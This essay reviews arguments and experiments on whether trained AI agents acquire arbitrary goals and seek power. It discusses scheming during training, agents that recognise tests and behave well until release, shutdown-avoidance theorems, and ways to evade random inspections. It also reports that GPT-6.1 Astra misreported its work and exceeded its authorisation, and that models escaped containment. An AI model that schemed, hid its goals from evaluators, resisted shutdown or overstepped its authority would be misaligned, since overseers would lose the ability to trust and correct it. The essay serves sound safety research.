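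The rearrangements would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, for example in a slightly different training environment. Thorstad doubts this for agents that learn their values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think that different parents and genes could easily have swapped those values. Adding more crimes to the example doesn't change this. If he values blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, some crime becomes the best option in 18 of the 24 ways to rearrange the four values, but upbringing doesn't assign people one of the 24 at random.

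This is a good reason not to treat all rearrangements as equally likely. Thorstad also claims that a superintelligent agent could conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity even if its moral learning were far from perfect. But an agent can conclude that people would prefer this without preferring it itself. A perfectly informed agent with a random utility function would know what people think of robbery, but that knowledge needn't change what it wants. Thorstad's argument therefore depends on training connecting the agent's goal to its moral knowledge. In support, he points out that language models show considerable moral understanding, and that many known cases of systems learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

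The old lady example is also an easy case, because an ordinary upbringing teaches people about robbery. People who agree completely about robbery can still disagree about whether to copy their minds onto computers. A powerful agent would have many options unlike anything in its training.

### Would counting predict that networks never learn?

The best-known dispute about counting concerns *scheming*, which is behaving well during training in order to get power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, thinks a fairly large part of the case for expecting scheming rests on some version of a counting argument. The argument is that a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well until training is over. So there are "more" possible schemers, and training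 will probably produce one unless something favours the alternatives.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything general. A network that has learned a real pattern must give specific answers to new questions, while one that has only memorised its training examples can give any answers. There are therefore far more ways to memorise, and by that reasoning training would nearly always produce a network that fails on new questions.

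They illustrate this with an experiment in which a network learned to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, and the network trained on 992 problems. Suppose we pick a function at random from all those that answer the 992 correctly. It gets each remaining problem right with probability 1/19,999, so the chance that it gets at least half of them right is roughly

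$$2^{100{,}000{,}000}\times 19{,}999^{-50{,}000{,}000}\approx 10^{-185{,}000{,}000}$$

Yet the trained network generalised to new problems. Belrose and Pope add that wider networks, which can express more functions, usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse.

Networks can generalise badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found networks that classified their training examples almost perfectly but did no better than random guessing on new ones, though they had to reward the networks for failing on new examples to find them. Ordinary training produced networks that got 98.5% of new examples right, even though the bad networks often had similar weights.

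Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which tells us to give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The principle works for dice because people make dice to be fair. In other cases, the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. A 2026 forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on it) is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Probabilities for a random goal also depend on how we choose it, as the different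 lotteries over goals showed.

A commenter replied that friendly goals are very unlikely under almost any process, unless we deliberately build in information about people. The post's author answered that hardly any of the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but that it should carry less weight the further it is from how systems actually learn. This is more reasonable than concluding that counting provides no evidence, because the addition example shows only that one particular count is useless.

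### What should we count?

Evan Hubinger agrees that we shouldn't count functions. He says that in his own counting arguments he counts the ways of *implementing* a function, and that this kind of count correctly predicts that networks generalise.

Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long, and we have a set of data points that lie on a straight line. If 100 bits are enough to describe the line, the other 900 can be anything, because the program never uses them. So $2^{900}$ programs produce the line. A program that stores the points one by one might need 400 bits for them. Even if its output can be anything everywhere else, only 600 bits are left, so there are at most $2^{600}$ such programs. Programs that produce the line therefore outnumber those that store the points by a factor of at least $2^{300}$.

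This way of counting may also favour schemers. Suppose a capable planner takes 200 of the 1,000 bits, and a description of what its designers want takes another 300. The other 500 bits are free, so $2^{500}$ programs have the right goal. Now suppose that a planner with *any* goal would behave well during training because doing so serves that goal. All 800 bits outside the planner can then hold an arbitrary goal, which gives up to $2^{800}$ programs. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay made essentially this argument, describing a program that reads its goal from whatever happens to be in memory. Such a system would have something very like a random utility function.

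Scheming differs from memorisation because training data can't distinguish a competent schemer from an honest system. The schemer gives the right answers for as long as training lasts, whereas a network that has only memorised its examples gets new questions wrong, so more varied training would expose it. But a system can only scheme this way if it can already plan and deceive. The commenter accepted that the agents in simple video games are nowhere near this, and that deception takes extra computation, which makes it less likely.

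Belrose and Pope also deny that a network resembles a program with a separate slot for its goal. They argue that keeping planning separate from goals means learning things that are useless for the task, and that training a whole network for a task generally works better. Belrose further objected that we can learn little about SGD by counting programs by length. Hubinger agreed that we should use the most realistic description of SGD's tendencies, but said it is hard to draw conclusions about deception from one. Turner, who sides with Belrose and Pope, thinks a proper argument would have to estimate how much of the space of possible network settings leads to scheming, which nobody has done.

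Carlsmith defends a vaguer version of the counting argument. Suppose all we know about Bob is that he went to a restaurant on Saturday, in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian. It would be strange to be confident that he didn't go to a Chinese one. If we then learn that he recently played golf, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, we know that he doesn't choose his leisure at random, but we learn little about his taste in food. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks we learn little about scheming from the fact that counting gives the wrong answer about memorisation, unless we can say what SGD prefers and show that schemers lack it.

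Belrose and Pope suggest that training may disfavour schemers, because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. Carlsmith responds to arguments of this kind by pointing out that a schemer pursues the same goal throughout, so it isn't obvious that it violates such a preference. He agrees that direct evidence about SGD would quickly outweigh any counting argument. His own counting argument is therefore a reason not to dismiss scheming when we know little, but it doesn't justify Belrose and Pope's estimate that the probability of scheming is 0.1% or less, or a confident prediction that training will produce a schemer.

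### Reward is not automatically the goal

Turner's own objection concerns what reward does. Textbooks often say that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward. In one of the simplest methods, after an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and gets reward $R$, the algorithm changes the network's numbers $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and the last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely in that state. Reward determines how large the change is. Nothing in the formula puts a desire for reward into the network.

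Suppose a kitchen robot gets a reward of 1 for making tea and 2 for making coffee, so training reinforces making coffee twice as strongly. The robot could also break into the computer that records its reward and set the number to a million, but it never tries this during training, so training never reinforces it. The optimal policy for this reward function is to break into the computer, but the trained robot makes coffee instead.

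Turner therefore thinks Bostrom was wrong to describe reinforcement learning as a way of creating systems that seek to maximise a reward signal. He acknowledges some contrary evidence, since human brains seem to learn from something like reward and people often care about things closely tied to it. A system that understood its own training might also come to seek reward, but the update rule alone doesn't guarantee this.

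Turner and colleagues had expected later work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* was a step in that direction. In 2024, Turner wrote that the idea of reward maximisers had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", citing his two papers on the subject. He now rejects the inference from what most reward functions favour to what training will probably produce, though he hasn't found a mistake in the proofs.

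He also disputes only some of the dangers attributed to AI. He doesn't find it plausible that companies will get a schemer just by training larger models on text and then lightly adjusting them with human feedback. He doesn't say this about systems that people deliberately train to act on their own, and he worries about people turning AI systems into agents and telling them to carry out large projects.

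Belrose and Pope argue that even a goal written inside a system may explain little of what it does. They describe a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate many plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. If it considers more and more plans, they expect it to find ones that fool the scorer, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. They don't expect it to start blackmailing administrators into cancelling surgery.

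That is plausible for this planner, because the scorer learned from ordinary medical plans, but the patient still doesn't get the operation. Carlsmith replies that goals can also explain behaviour in a stronger sense. For example, somebody buys a flight to New York because they want to be there and see that the flight will get them there. The more a trained system plans in this way, the more reason we have to ask which goal it has.

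### Why training misses its target

If reward doesn't automatically become the goal, then a well-chosen reward doesn't either. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make a similar point about machine learning in general. They criticise what they call the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption*, the belief that training produces a model that fully achieves the objective its developers specified. If $\mathcal L$ measures how badly a model does in the real world, $f^*$ is the best possible model and $\hat f$ is the one that training produces, then

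$$\mathcal L(\hat f)-\mathcal L(f^*)=\text{approximation error}+\text{estimation error}+\text{optimisation error}$$

Suppose a company wants a network to recognise insects in photographs. The best possible program would get 1% of new photographs wrong. No setting of this network gets fewer than 2% wrong, so the approximation error is one percentage point. The setting that best fits the company's own photographs gets 6% of new ones wrong, which adds an estimation error of four points. Training stops before it finds that setting and produces one that gets 7% wrong, so the optimisation error is one point.

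Stopping training early can produce a network that does better on new photographs than the one that fits the old photographs best, so Maier and colleagues are not quite right to say that none of the three errors can be negative. But the total can't be negative, and in practice it is never exactly 0.

They think estimation error matters most because it changes what the network learns to do. If nearly all the insects in the company's photographs are on leaves, the network may learn to detect leaves. It will then do well on similar photographs and fail when an insect is on a tablecloth. Maier and colleagues add that far more models fit a limited set of examples than achieve the real objective. As the addition network showed, we can't infer from this which of those models training will find.

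They show that training doesn't deliver exactly the stated objective, but not that it delivers a random one. A network that gets 93% of new photographs right fails the assumption but has learned a lot about what the company wanted. Even a network that looks for leaves has learned something related to insects. The remaining error could still be very dangerous if an exact maximiser used the network's scores as its goal, since one wrong score in a thousand was enough at the railway junction. Maier and colleagues call for a limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose systems, because they think nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm.

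### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training while keeping the theorems. They suppose that an agent learns a reward function as its goal, which may differ from the one its developers used. A reward function is *training-compatible* if, in every state the agent visited during training, the trained agent's action is the best one according to that function. They assume that training is equally likely to give the agent any of the training-compatible functions.

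Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible with the training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar's main result concerns a trained agent in a new state from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. If the agent shuts down, it visits the shutdown state once and collects that state's reward once. If it stays on, it can reach other new states and visit them repeatedly. All rewards are 0 or more. Let $V$ be the number of discounted visits the agent makes to one of these other states, counted as in Turner's theorems but starting from its next step. If the agent arrives on its third step and then stays forever, a discount rate of 0.9 gives $0.9^2+0.9^3+\dots=8.1$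 visits, while a discount rate of 0.5 gives half a visit. $V$ grows without limit as the discount rate approaches 1, which makes the agent more patient.

If $V$ is greater than 1 and the agent's goal makes shutting down the best choice, the reward for shutting down must be larger than the reward for the other state, which the agent could have collected $V$ times. If we swap the two rewards, the agent can collect the larger one $V$ times by staying on or the smaller one once by shutting down, so it stays on. The swap changes only the values of states the agent never visited in training, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal is training-compatible too.

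If there are $n$ states like this, there are $n$ different swaps, and each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that don't. At least

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the training-compatible goals therefore make the agent avoid shutdown. With 99 such states, that is at least 99%. The true figure can be considerably higher than this minimum. With a single alternative, $V=8.1$ and both rewards uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is best only if its reward is more than 8.1 times the other. This happens about 6% of the time, whereas the theorem allows anything up to 50%.

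This partly answers Thorstad, because Krakovna and Kramar hold fixed the parts of the goal that training determined and rearrange only the rest. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is drawn at random from those compatible with training, that the environment is finite, that no reward is negative, that the agent is patient, and that the new situation is cut off from the training situations. They want future work to relax these assumptions.

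The swaps may also fail if the agent could have reached the new states during training but stayed away from them, because a goal that gives one of those states an enormous reward may not fit that behavior. The theorem is therefore more convincing for options that the agent didn't have in training than for options that it turned down.

The most doubtful assumption is the random pick, which treats untrained values much as Belrose and Pope's parody treats the answers to new addition problems. In CoinRun, countless strange reward functions fit the training levels and reward something arbitrary everywhere else, but the agent learned the simple goal of getting to the end, which was wrong but closely related to the intended goal of getting the coin. Putting the coin in a random place in just a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix the problem. Countless strange goals fit those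 levels too, so a uniform draw would probably still have produced one of them.

### How much does training have to cover?

In Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, training never touches the value of shutdown. Suppose instead that developers successfully train an agent to value shutdown at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. There are $k$ other outcomes that training never touched, and their values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The agent knows all the values and can bring about any of the outcomes. Shutdown remains the best with probability

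$$0.9^k$$

| Untrained outcomes | Shutdown best if training sets it at 0.9 | Shutdown best if its value is random too |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1% |

With 10 other outcomes, the training makes the agent much more likely to accept shutdown. With 34 or more, it makes the agent less likely to accept shutdown than if the developers had done nothing. Among 100 random values, for example, about ten will be higher than the 0.9 that training gives shutdown, and an untrained value for shutdown would have had a better chance of being the highest.

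But if training also holds every other outcome below 0.9, the agent always prefers shutdown, however many outcomes there are. If training holds only 95 of the 100 outcomes below 0.9 and leaves five untouched, shutdown is best with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%.

Developers can't train an agent on every outcome separately, so a lot depends on how training on some outcomes affects the values of the others. If the 100 untrained outcomes fall into ten groups and everything in a group has the same value, the probability that shutdown is best goes back up to 35%. If training on similar cases leaves each untrained outcome with only a 1% chance of exceeding 0.9, and these chances are independent, the probability is 37%. Belrose and Pope's examples give reason to expect that training affects the values of untrained outcomes, but they don't show that the effect is large enough. A network can be right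 about 98.5% of new examples and still misjudge many outcomes that a perfectly informed agent could choose.

### Which comes first, the goal or the knowledge?

So far, we have treated the agent's goal and knowledge as fixed before it makes a choice. In training, both develop gradually, and the order in which they develop can affect which goal survives. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) argues that a system with a bad long-term goal would behave well for as long as it expected people to penalise it for behaving badly. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, so training would reinforce the bad goal behind it. Once the system recognised that training was over, it would seek power more directly.

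For this to happen, the system must already have the bad goal when it comes to understand its situation. Suppose an assistant learns to want long conversations because users who chat for longer tend to give it better ratings. It works out only later that it is in training and that its developers would correct this goal. From then on, it ends conversations whenever the developers would want it to, so they see nothing to correct and it keeps its goal.

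If the assistant understands well what its developers are asking for before it starts to form long-term goals, early training might only need to attach its behaviour to an idea it already has. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, thinks the order is crucial for this reason. Modern systems usually learn to predict text (pre-training) before they learn to carry out tasks. Wheaton argues that long-term goals and awareness of being in training are both very unlikely to appear during pre-training, and that the dangerous orderings are unlikely afterwards.

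Learning about people first doesn't rule out every bad goal. A system that understands its developers well may also understand how they calculate its reward, and come to pursue that reward. Wheaton sets such systems aside as a separate problem. The argument also applies less clearly to an agent that learns from reward alone, since the agent may learn its goals and its knowledge together.

The order in which a system gains knowledge and goals matters most if we take perfect knowledge literally. Suppose a system knew everything from the first day of training, already had a random long-term goal, and expected training to change that goal if it misbehaved. If behaving well for now served its goal, it would do so from the start. Training would have nothing to correct, and the random utility function would survive mostly intact. A real network starts out ignorant and makes mistakes for a long time,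 so training has already shaped its goals a great deal by the time it knows enough to protect them.

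## Does selection by developers and markets remove dangerous goals?

After training a system, a developer can still decide not to release it. This is called *selection*. It determines which systems people use but, unlike training, doesn't change a system's goals. Customers also select when they keep one product and cancel another.

Critics of the argument about random utility functions can also object that developers and customers reject systems with dangerous goals. Nobody would sell or buy a robot that takes its goal from an untrained network. Even if training sometimes produces strange goals, the systems in use have passed tests and pleased customers, so their goals are far from random.

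*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives an early version of this objection. Grace doubts that the market will favour machines that come close to maximising a utility function, because machines as destructive as people fear will also go wrong in smaller ways that customers will notice. Employers already tend to prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw. Grace imagines a machine that tidies a house without looking for new ways to do it, by following a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway.

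She also argues that AI systems make untrustworthy employees because nobody can verify their values. This makes even a system with good values less attractive to employers, who may hire a person with simpler tools instead. Grace grants that a big enough advantage in ability could outweigh this. One reader replied that an AI told to be the best possible investor will earn more than one told to behave like a human investor. That gives customers a reason to buy the more dangerous product, at least until it does something they dislike.

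Selection for usefulness could also remove harmless systems. An agent whose favourite outcome is its own shutdown is safe but does no work. Developers choosing among agents with random utility functions would probably discard it first.

### How much can a test do?

Call a system dangerous if it would cause a catastrophe after release. Let $p$ be the fraction of candidates that are dangerous, and let $c$ be the fraction of dangerous candidates that a test catches. If the test passes every safe system, the dangerous share of those that pass is

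$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)}$$

Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous systems and passes every safe one. If 500 of 1,000 candidates are dangerous, 50 dangerous systems and 500 safe ones pass, so 9% of those that pass are dangerous. If 990 are dangerous, 99 dangerous systems and 10 safe ones pass, so 91% of those that pass are dangerous. The test is therefore fairly reassuring if training usually produces safe systems, but almost useless if it rarely does.

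More tests help if their mistakes are independent. Each test then divides the odds of danger by ten, so four tests reduce the share of dangerous systems among those that pass from 99% to just under 1%. But in the world of 300 facts, only about one random utility function in a million left people alive. Six tests would bring the odds there down to about even, and the developer would need about a million candidates to find one safe system, which is more large systems than any company can train.

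Selection can also supply only a limited amount of information about human values. Choosing one of $N$ finished systems with random goals adds at most $\log_2 N$ bits, however good the tests are, so choosing the best of 1,000 candidates adds at most about 10 bits. This could be enough in the easiest case of the specification theorem, which required about 4 bits, but not in the case that required four million, where most of the information has to come from training.

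The risk also depends on what developers do after a failed test. If 99% of candidates are dangerous and a developer tests only one, it releases a dangerous system about 10% of the time and usually releases nothing. If it keeps building replacements until one passes, it releases a dangerous system 91% of the time. The risk rises with the number of developers too. If ten developers each release one system with an independent 9% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 61%.

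### When the system recognises the test

These figures depend on a dangerous system behaving the same way in a test as it would after release. A perfectly informed agent knows when somebody is testing it and what will happen if it fails. If release would serve its goal, it behaves well until then. Passing the test therefore leaves the probability of danger unchanged, whether it was 50% or 99%.

Agents that recognise only some tests fall in between. The table assumes that a dangerous system passes every test it recognises and fails 90% of the others.

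| Tests that dangerous systems recognise | Dangerous share after passing, if half of candidates are dangerous | Dangerous share after passing, if 99% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 91% |
| Half | 35% | 98% |
| Nine in ten | 48% | 99% |
| All | 50% | 99% |

Repeated testing is also less useful if systems can recognize a test. If the 10% of dangerous systems that pass the first test do so because they can tell they are being tested, they will pass the next 20 tests too.

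A test may still catch perfectly informed agents that gain nothing from being released. Suppose that, of 100 candidates, one is safe, 49 are dangerous but care only about the next few minutes, and 50 are dangerous and patient. The impatient ones pursue their goals openly during the test, and the developer discards them. That leaves 51 systems, 50 of them dangerous and patient. The test has removed nearly half of the dangerous candidates, but those that remain are the ones with the most reason to seek power.

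Real systems know much less, but they sometimes recognise tests, which is called *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that after training meant to stop them from acting covertly, models more often remarked in their written reasoning that they were in a test. This makes it harder to tell how much of their improved behaviour would continue outside tests. A harmless system can also notice a test, so the finding doesn't show that the models were hiding a goal.

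Random inspections can give developers some protection, because perfect knowledge doesn't include knowing how a random draw will turn out. Suppose an agent's actions wait in a queue, and a later draw determines whether somebody inspects them before they take effect. The earlier agent should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 40%. If inspection always stops a takeover and nothing else does, that agent leaves people alone whenever the chance of inspection is above 60%. But safe agents leave people alone too, so the developer still doesn't know which systems to discard, and the protection lasts only as long as the inspections continue.

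### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. In some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users about its work.

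The decision is good evidence that developers do select, because just before its annual developer conference, OpenAI gave up a product it had meant to put into ChatGPT. But Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, adds that the model had improved in some respects, such as being less prone to avoid tasks, and that OpenAI gave no new release date.

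GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved in tests, so its case is little evidence of whether tests would catch a system that hid its goal. The reports also don't show that it had a goal unrelated to what its users wanted, because a model that pursues its assigned task too aggressively might also exceed its authority and misreport its work.

Selection before release also can't prevent harm during testing, because a developer has to run a system to test it. According to Free Press Journal, two OpenAI models had escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, earlier that summer.

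### Does competition favour the wrong systems?

Developers and customers select for more than safety. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour systems that gain influence at people's expense. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three, since companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

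A system can spread because it is useful, because it only appears useful, or because its owner would find it hard to do without. Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI never to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can and more, so it will generally do better for its owner, which gives other companies a reason to copy it. He also points out that developers replaced chess programs whose rules they could inspect with neural networks that play better but are harder to understand.

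If Hendrycks is right, competition makes goals less random without making them safer. But he uses "selfish" for any behaviour that helps a system spread to people's detriment, whether or not the system intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word even to AIs that help people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret. Systems that are selfish in this sense could become common without any of them having the goal of disempowering people.

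Whether systems that bend the rules take over the market depends on how often people catch them. Suppose these systems start at 1% of the market, and their numbers grow 5% more than other systems' in each round of adoption. They will make up half the market after about 94 rounds. But if people find and withdraw more than about 4.8% of them in each round, their share will shrink. Rare but thorough inspections would therefore be enough to keep systems with a small advantage from spreading, provided that the systems can't tell when an inspection is coming.

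The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich give the fullest reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* They point out that Lewontin's three conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets all three, yet breeders have produced many gentle and obedient dogs by refusing to breed from aggressive ones. Natural selection tends to produce selfish animals when nobody controls which of them reproduce. AI developers do have this kind of control, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich add that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, because people have bred some dogs to fight and an army might select AI systems for being lethal.

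Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition has to make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards and investigators study every accident. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and its designers understand it less well. AI also differs from aircraft if the danger is a permanent catastrophe, because people who had lost control for good couldn't withdraw the product or fix it, as they can after a plane crash.

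The comparison with dogs also becomes weaker as systems learn more, because a dog doesn't know what its breeder is looking for. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that works out what it is being selected for and hides its selfishness, and reply that the example assumes the selfishness it was supposed to explain. This is a good answer to the argument that selection creates selfish systems, but it doesn't help against an agent that already has a random utility function. Such an agent may hide its goal because being released would help achieve it. They accept that catastrophes of this kind are possible, but set them aside because natural selection wouldn't be the cause.

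Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models lack the drives that natural selection gave to living things. On this view, they have no motive of their own to survive or dominate, because they produce outputs for people and take their goals from users' requests. But Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct, because it can't play chess when it is off. Heylighen answers that no physical machine could compute a realistic utility function, because there are far too many possible outcomes. That is a reason to doubt that real systems resemble the ideal agent, but it doesn't show that the ideal agent is safe, because we have assumed that it has unlimited computation.

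The dispute has since turned to how long people will control which systems get copied. In a paper about AI systems that can evolve, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous, but he thinks they overstate how close it is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that people should take precautions against serious or irreversible harm before the science is certain.

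*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes giving regulators a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve. Such a measure would help with systems that gradually drift out of human control. But a perfectly informed agent with a long-term goal might need only one opportunity to copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control, after which the developer could no longer discard it.

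## What have simulations and tests of AI systems shown?

Researchers can give an agent a random goal and perfect knowledge of its environment, as long as the environment is tiny. In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022), Edouard Harris and Simon Suo did this in a maze of 31 squares. They used POWERplay, a toolkit built at Harris's company, Gladstone AI, to compute each position's power in Turner's sense (the average optimal value over many random reward functions).

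### Two agents in a maze

With only one agent in the maze, the discount rate determines which squares have the most power. At a discount rate of 0.01, the agent cares about little beyond its next move, so all the junctions have about the same power and dead ends have the least. At 0.99, power concentrates in a few squares near the centre, because a patient agent there is never far from its favourite square, wherever that is.

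Harris and Suo then added a second agent, so that one represents a person and the other an AI. A state is now a pair of positions, which makes 31 × 31 = 961 states, and each agent has an independent random reward for every state. The person learns the best policy for a world in which the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then held that policy fixed and computed the AI's best response to it. The AI therefore knows the maze and exactly how the person will behave, while the person never adapts to the AI. This is meant to represent an AI that learns much faster than people do.

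At a discount rate of 0.1, the person's power in one square is 0.680 when the AI is in a nearby corridor and 0.653 when the AI is at a junction, where it has more options. Over all 961 states, the correlation between the two agents' power is −0.54, so positions that are good for one tend to be bad for the other, even though their goals are unrelated. At a discount rate of 0.99, the correlation is −0.32.

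In the earlier experiments, the agents could pass through each other. When Harris and Suo stopped them from sharing a square, the correlation became −0.45 at both discount rates. For the impatient agents, this is a milder conflict than before, because both lose options when they stand side by side and so do better by keeping apart. For the patient agents, the conflict is worse, because the AI can now trap the person in a dead-end corridor by blocking the exit. The AI has the most power in exactly those states where it is close enough to do this. Harris and Suo were surprised that the trap began to matter rather suddenly, at a discount rate somewhere above 0.9.

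These figures measure what the AI could do from each state, so a state in which it could trap the person counts as powerful even if an AI with a particular goal would seldom do so. The AI also looks stronger than it would against somebody who learned, because the person can't adapt.

The conflict also depends on what the goals are about. Each agent has a random reward for every pair of positions, so the AI cares where the person stands. If each agent cared only about its own square and they could pass through each other, each agent's power would depend only on its own position, and the correlation over all 961 states would be exactly 0. The maze therefore illustrates the independent lottery, in which an agent has preferences about nearly everything, and is weaker evidence about an AI that is indifferent to people.

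An earlier experiment on a grid of nine squares suggests how similar two agents' goals must be before the conflict between them disappears. When the goals were unrelated, the correlation between the agents' power was about −0.5. It rose to 0 when the goals were identical in about a fifth of the draws, and to 1 when they were always identical. The one-fifth figure depends on this way of mixing the goals, and Harris and Suo present their results as examples rather than a systematic study.

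### Protecting a random goal in SafeLife

If very different goals depend on the same things, a designer might be able to use a random goal to protect other goals. Turner develops a method based on this idea, *attainable utility preservation*, in the first part of his thesis. Designers can't list everything a factory robot shouldn't break, but spilt paint gets in the way of many goals, including ones they forgot to mention. A robot that keeps its ability to pursue random goals may therefore keep its ability to pursue the right one, and the designers can correct its reward later.

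The method subtracts a penalty from the reward $R$ for the agent's task:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could get for random goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal. $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is the same quantity if it did nothing for one step instead of taking action $a$. There are $n$ random goals, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

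Suppose a robot would gain 0.2 by taking a shortcut that breaks a vase, but breaking it would lower the value the robot could attain for its one random goal from 8 to 5. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the penalty for this change is 0.3, which is more than the gain, so the robot goes around the vase. An action that raised the attainable value from 8 to 11 would incur the same penalty, because the formula penalises changes in either direction. With many random goals, the average attainable value is close to power, so the penalty discourages the robot from gaining a lot of power as well as from breaking things.

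*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid and gets reward for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which do not affect the reward. To measure damage, the researchers compared the positions of the green cells at the end of each game with the positions they would have had if the agent had never acted.

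The agent had one random goal. To create it, the researchers had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number, which became the goal's reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could get from different situations, and then 3.9 million steps learning its actual task with the penalty.

| Task | Damage, compared with the same algorithm without the penalty | Task reward |
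|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Agents with a simpler penalty, for any change from the starting position, often did less damage when the rest of the grid was static. But they earned less reward, and usually none when new cells kept appearing. The simpler penalty treats every change alike, whereas Turner and colleagues' penalty is small for changes the agent can easily undo, such as moving a crate.

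The random goal contained no information about what the designers wanted, but it did reflect the environment, because the network had learned it from images of the game. Turner and colleagues also tried a more random goal, which gave random weights to the parts of a shrunken image. Using this goal removed 48% of the damage in the task with new yellow cells but only a little in the others. Independent random rewards for every state, like those in the maze, would have taken far too long to learn in such a large game.

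The experiment bears on random goals and power because one arbitrary goal protected green patterns that nobody had designed it to protect. Turner and colleagues suspect that an action which makes one goal harder to achieve usually makes many others harder too. If so, otherwise unrelated goals share many of their means, as instrumental convergence requires. However, they couldn't explain why agents with four or eight random goals did surprisingly badly, since more goals should give a better estimate of what is worth preserving.

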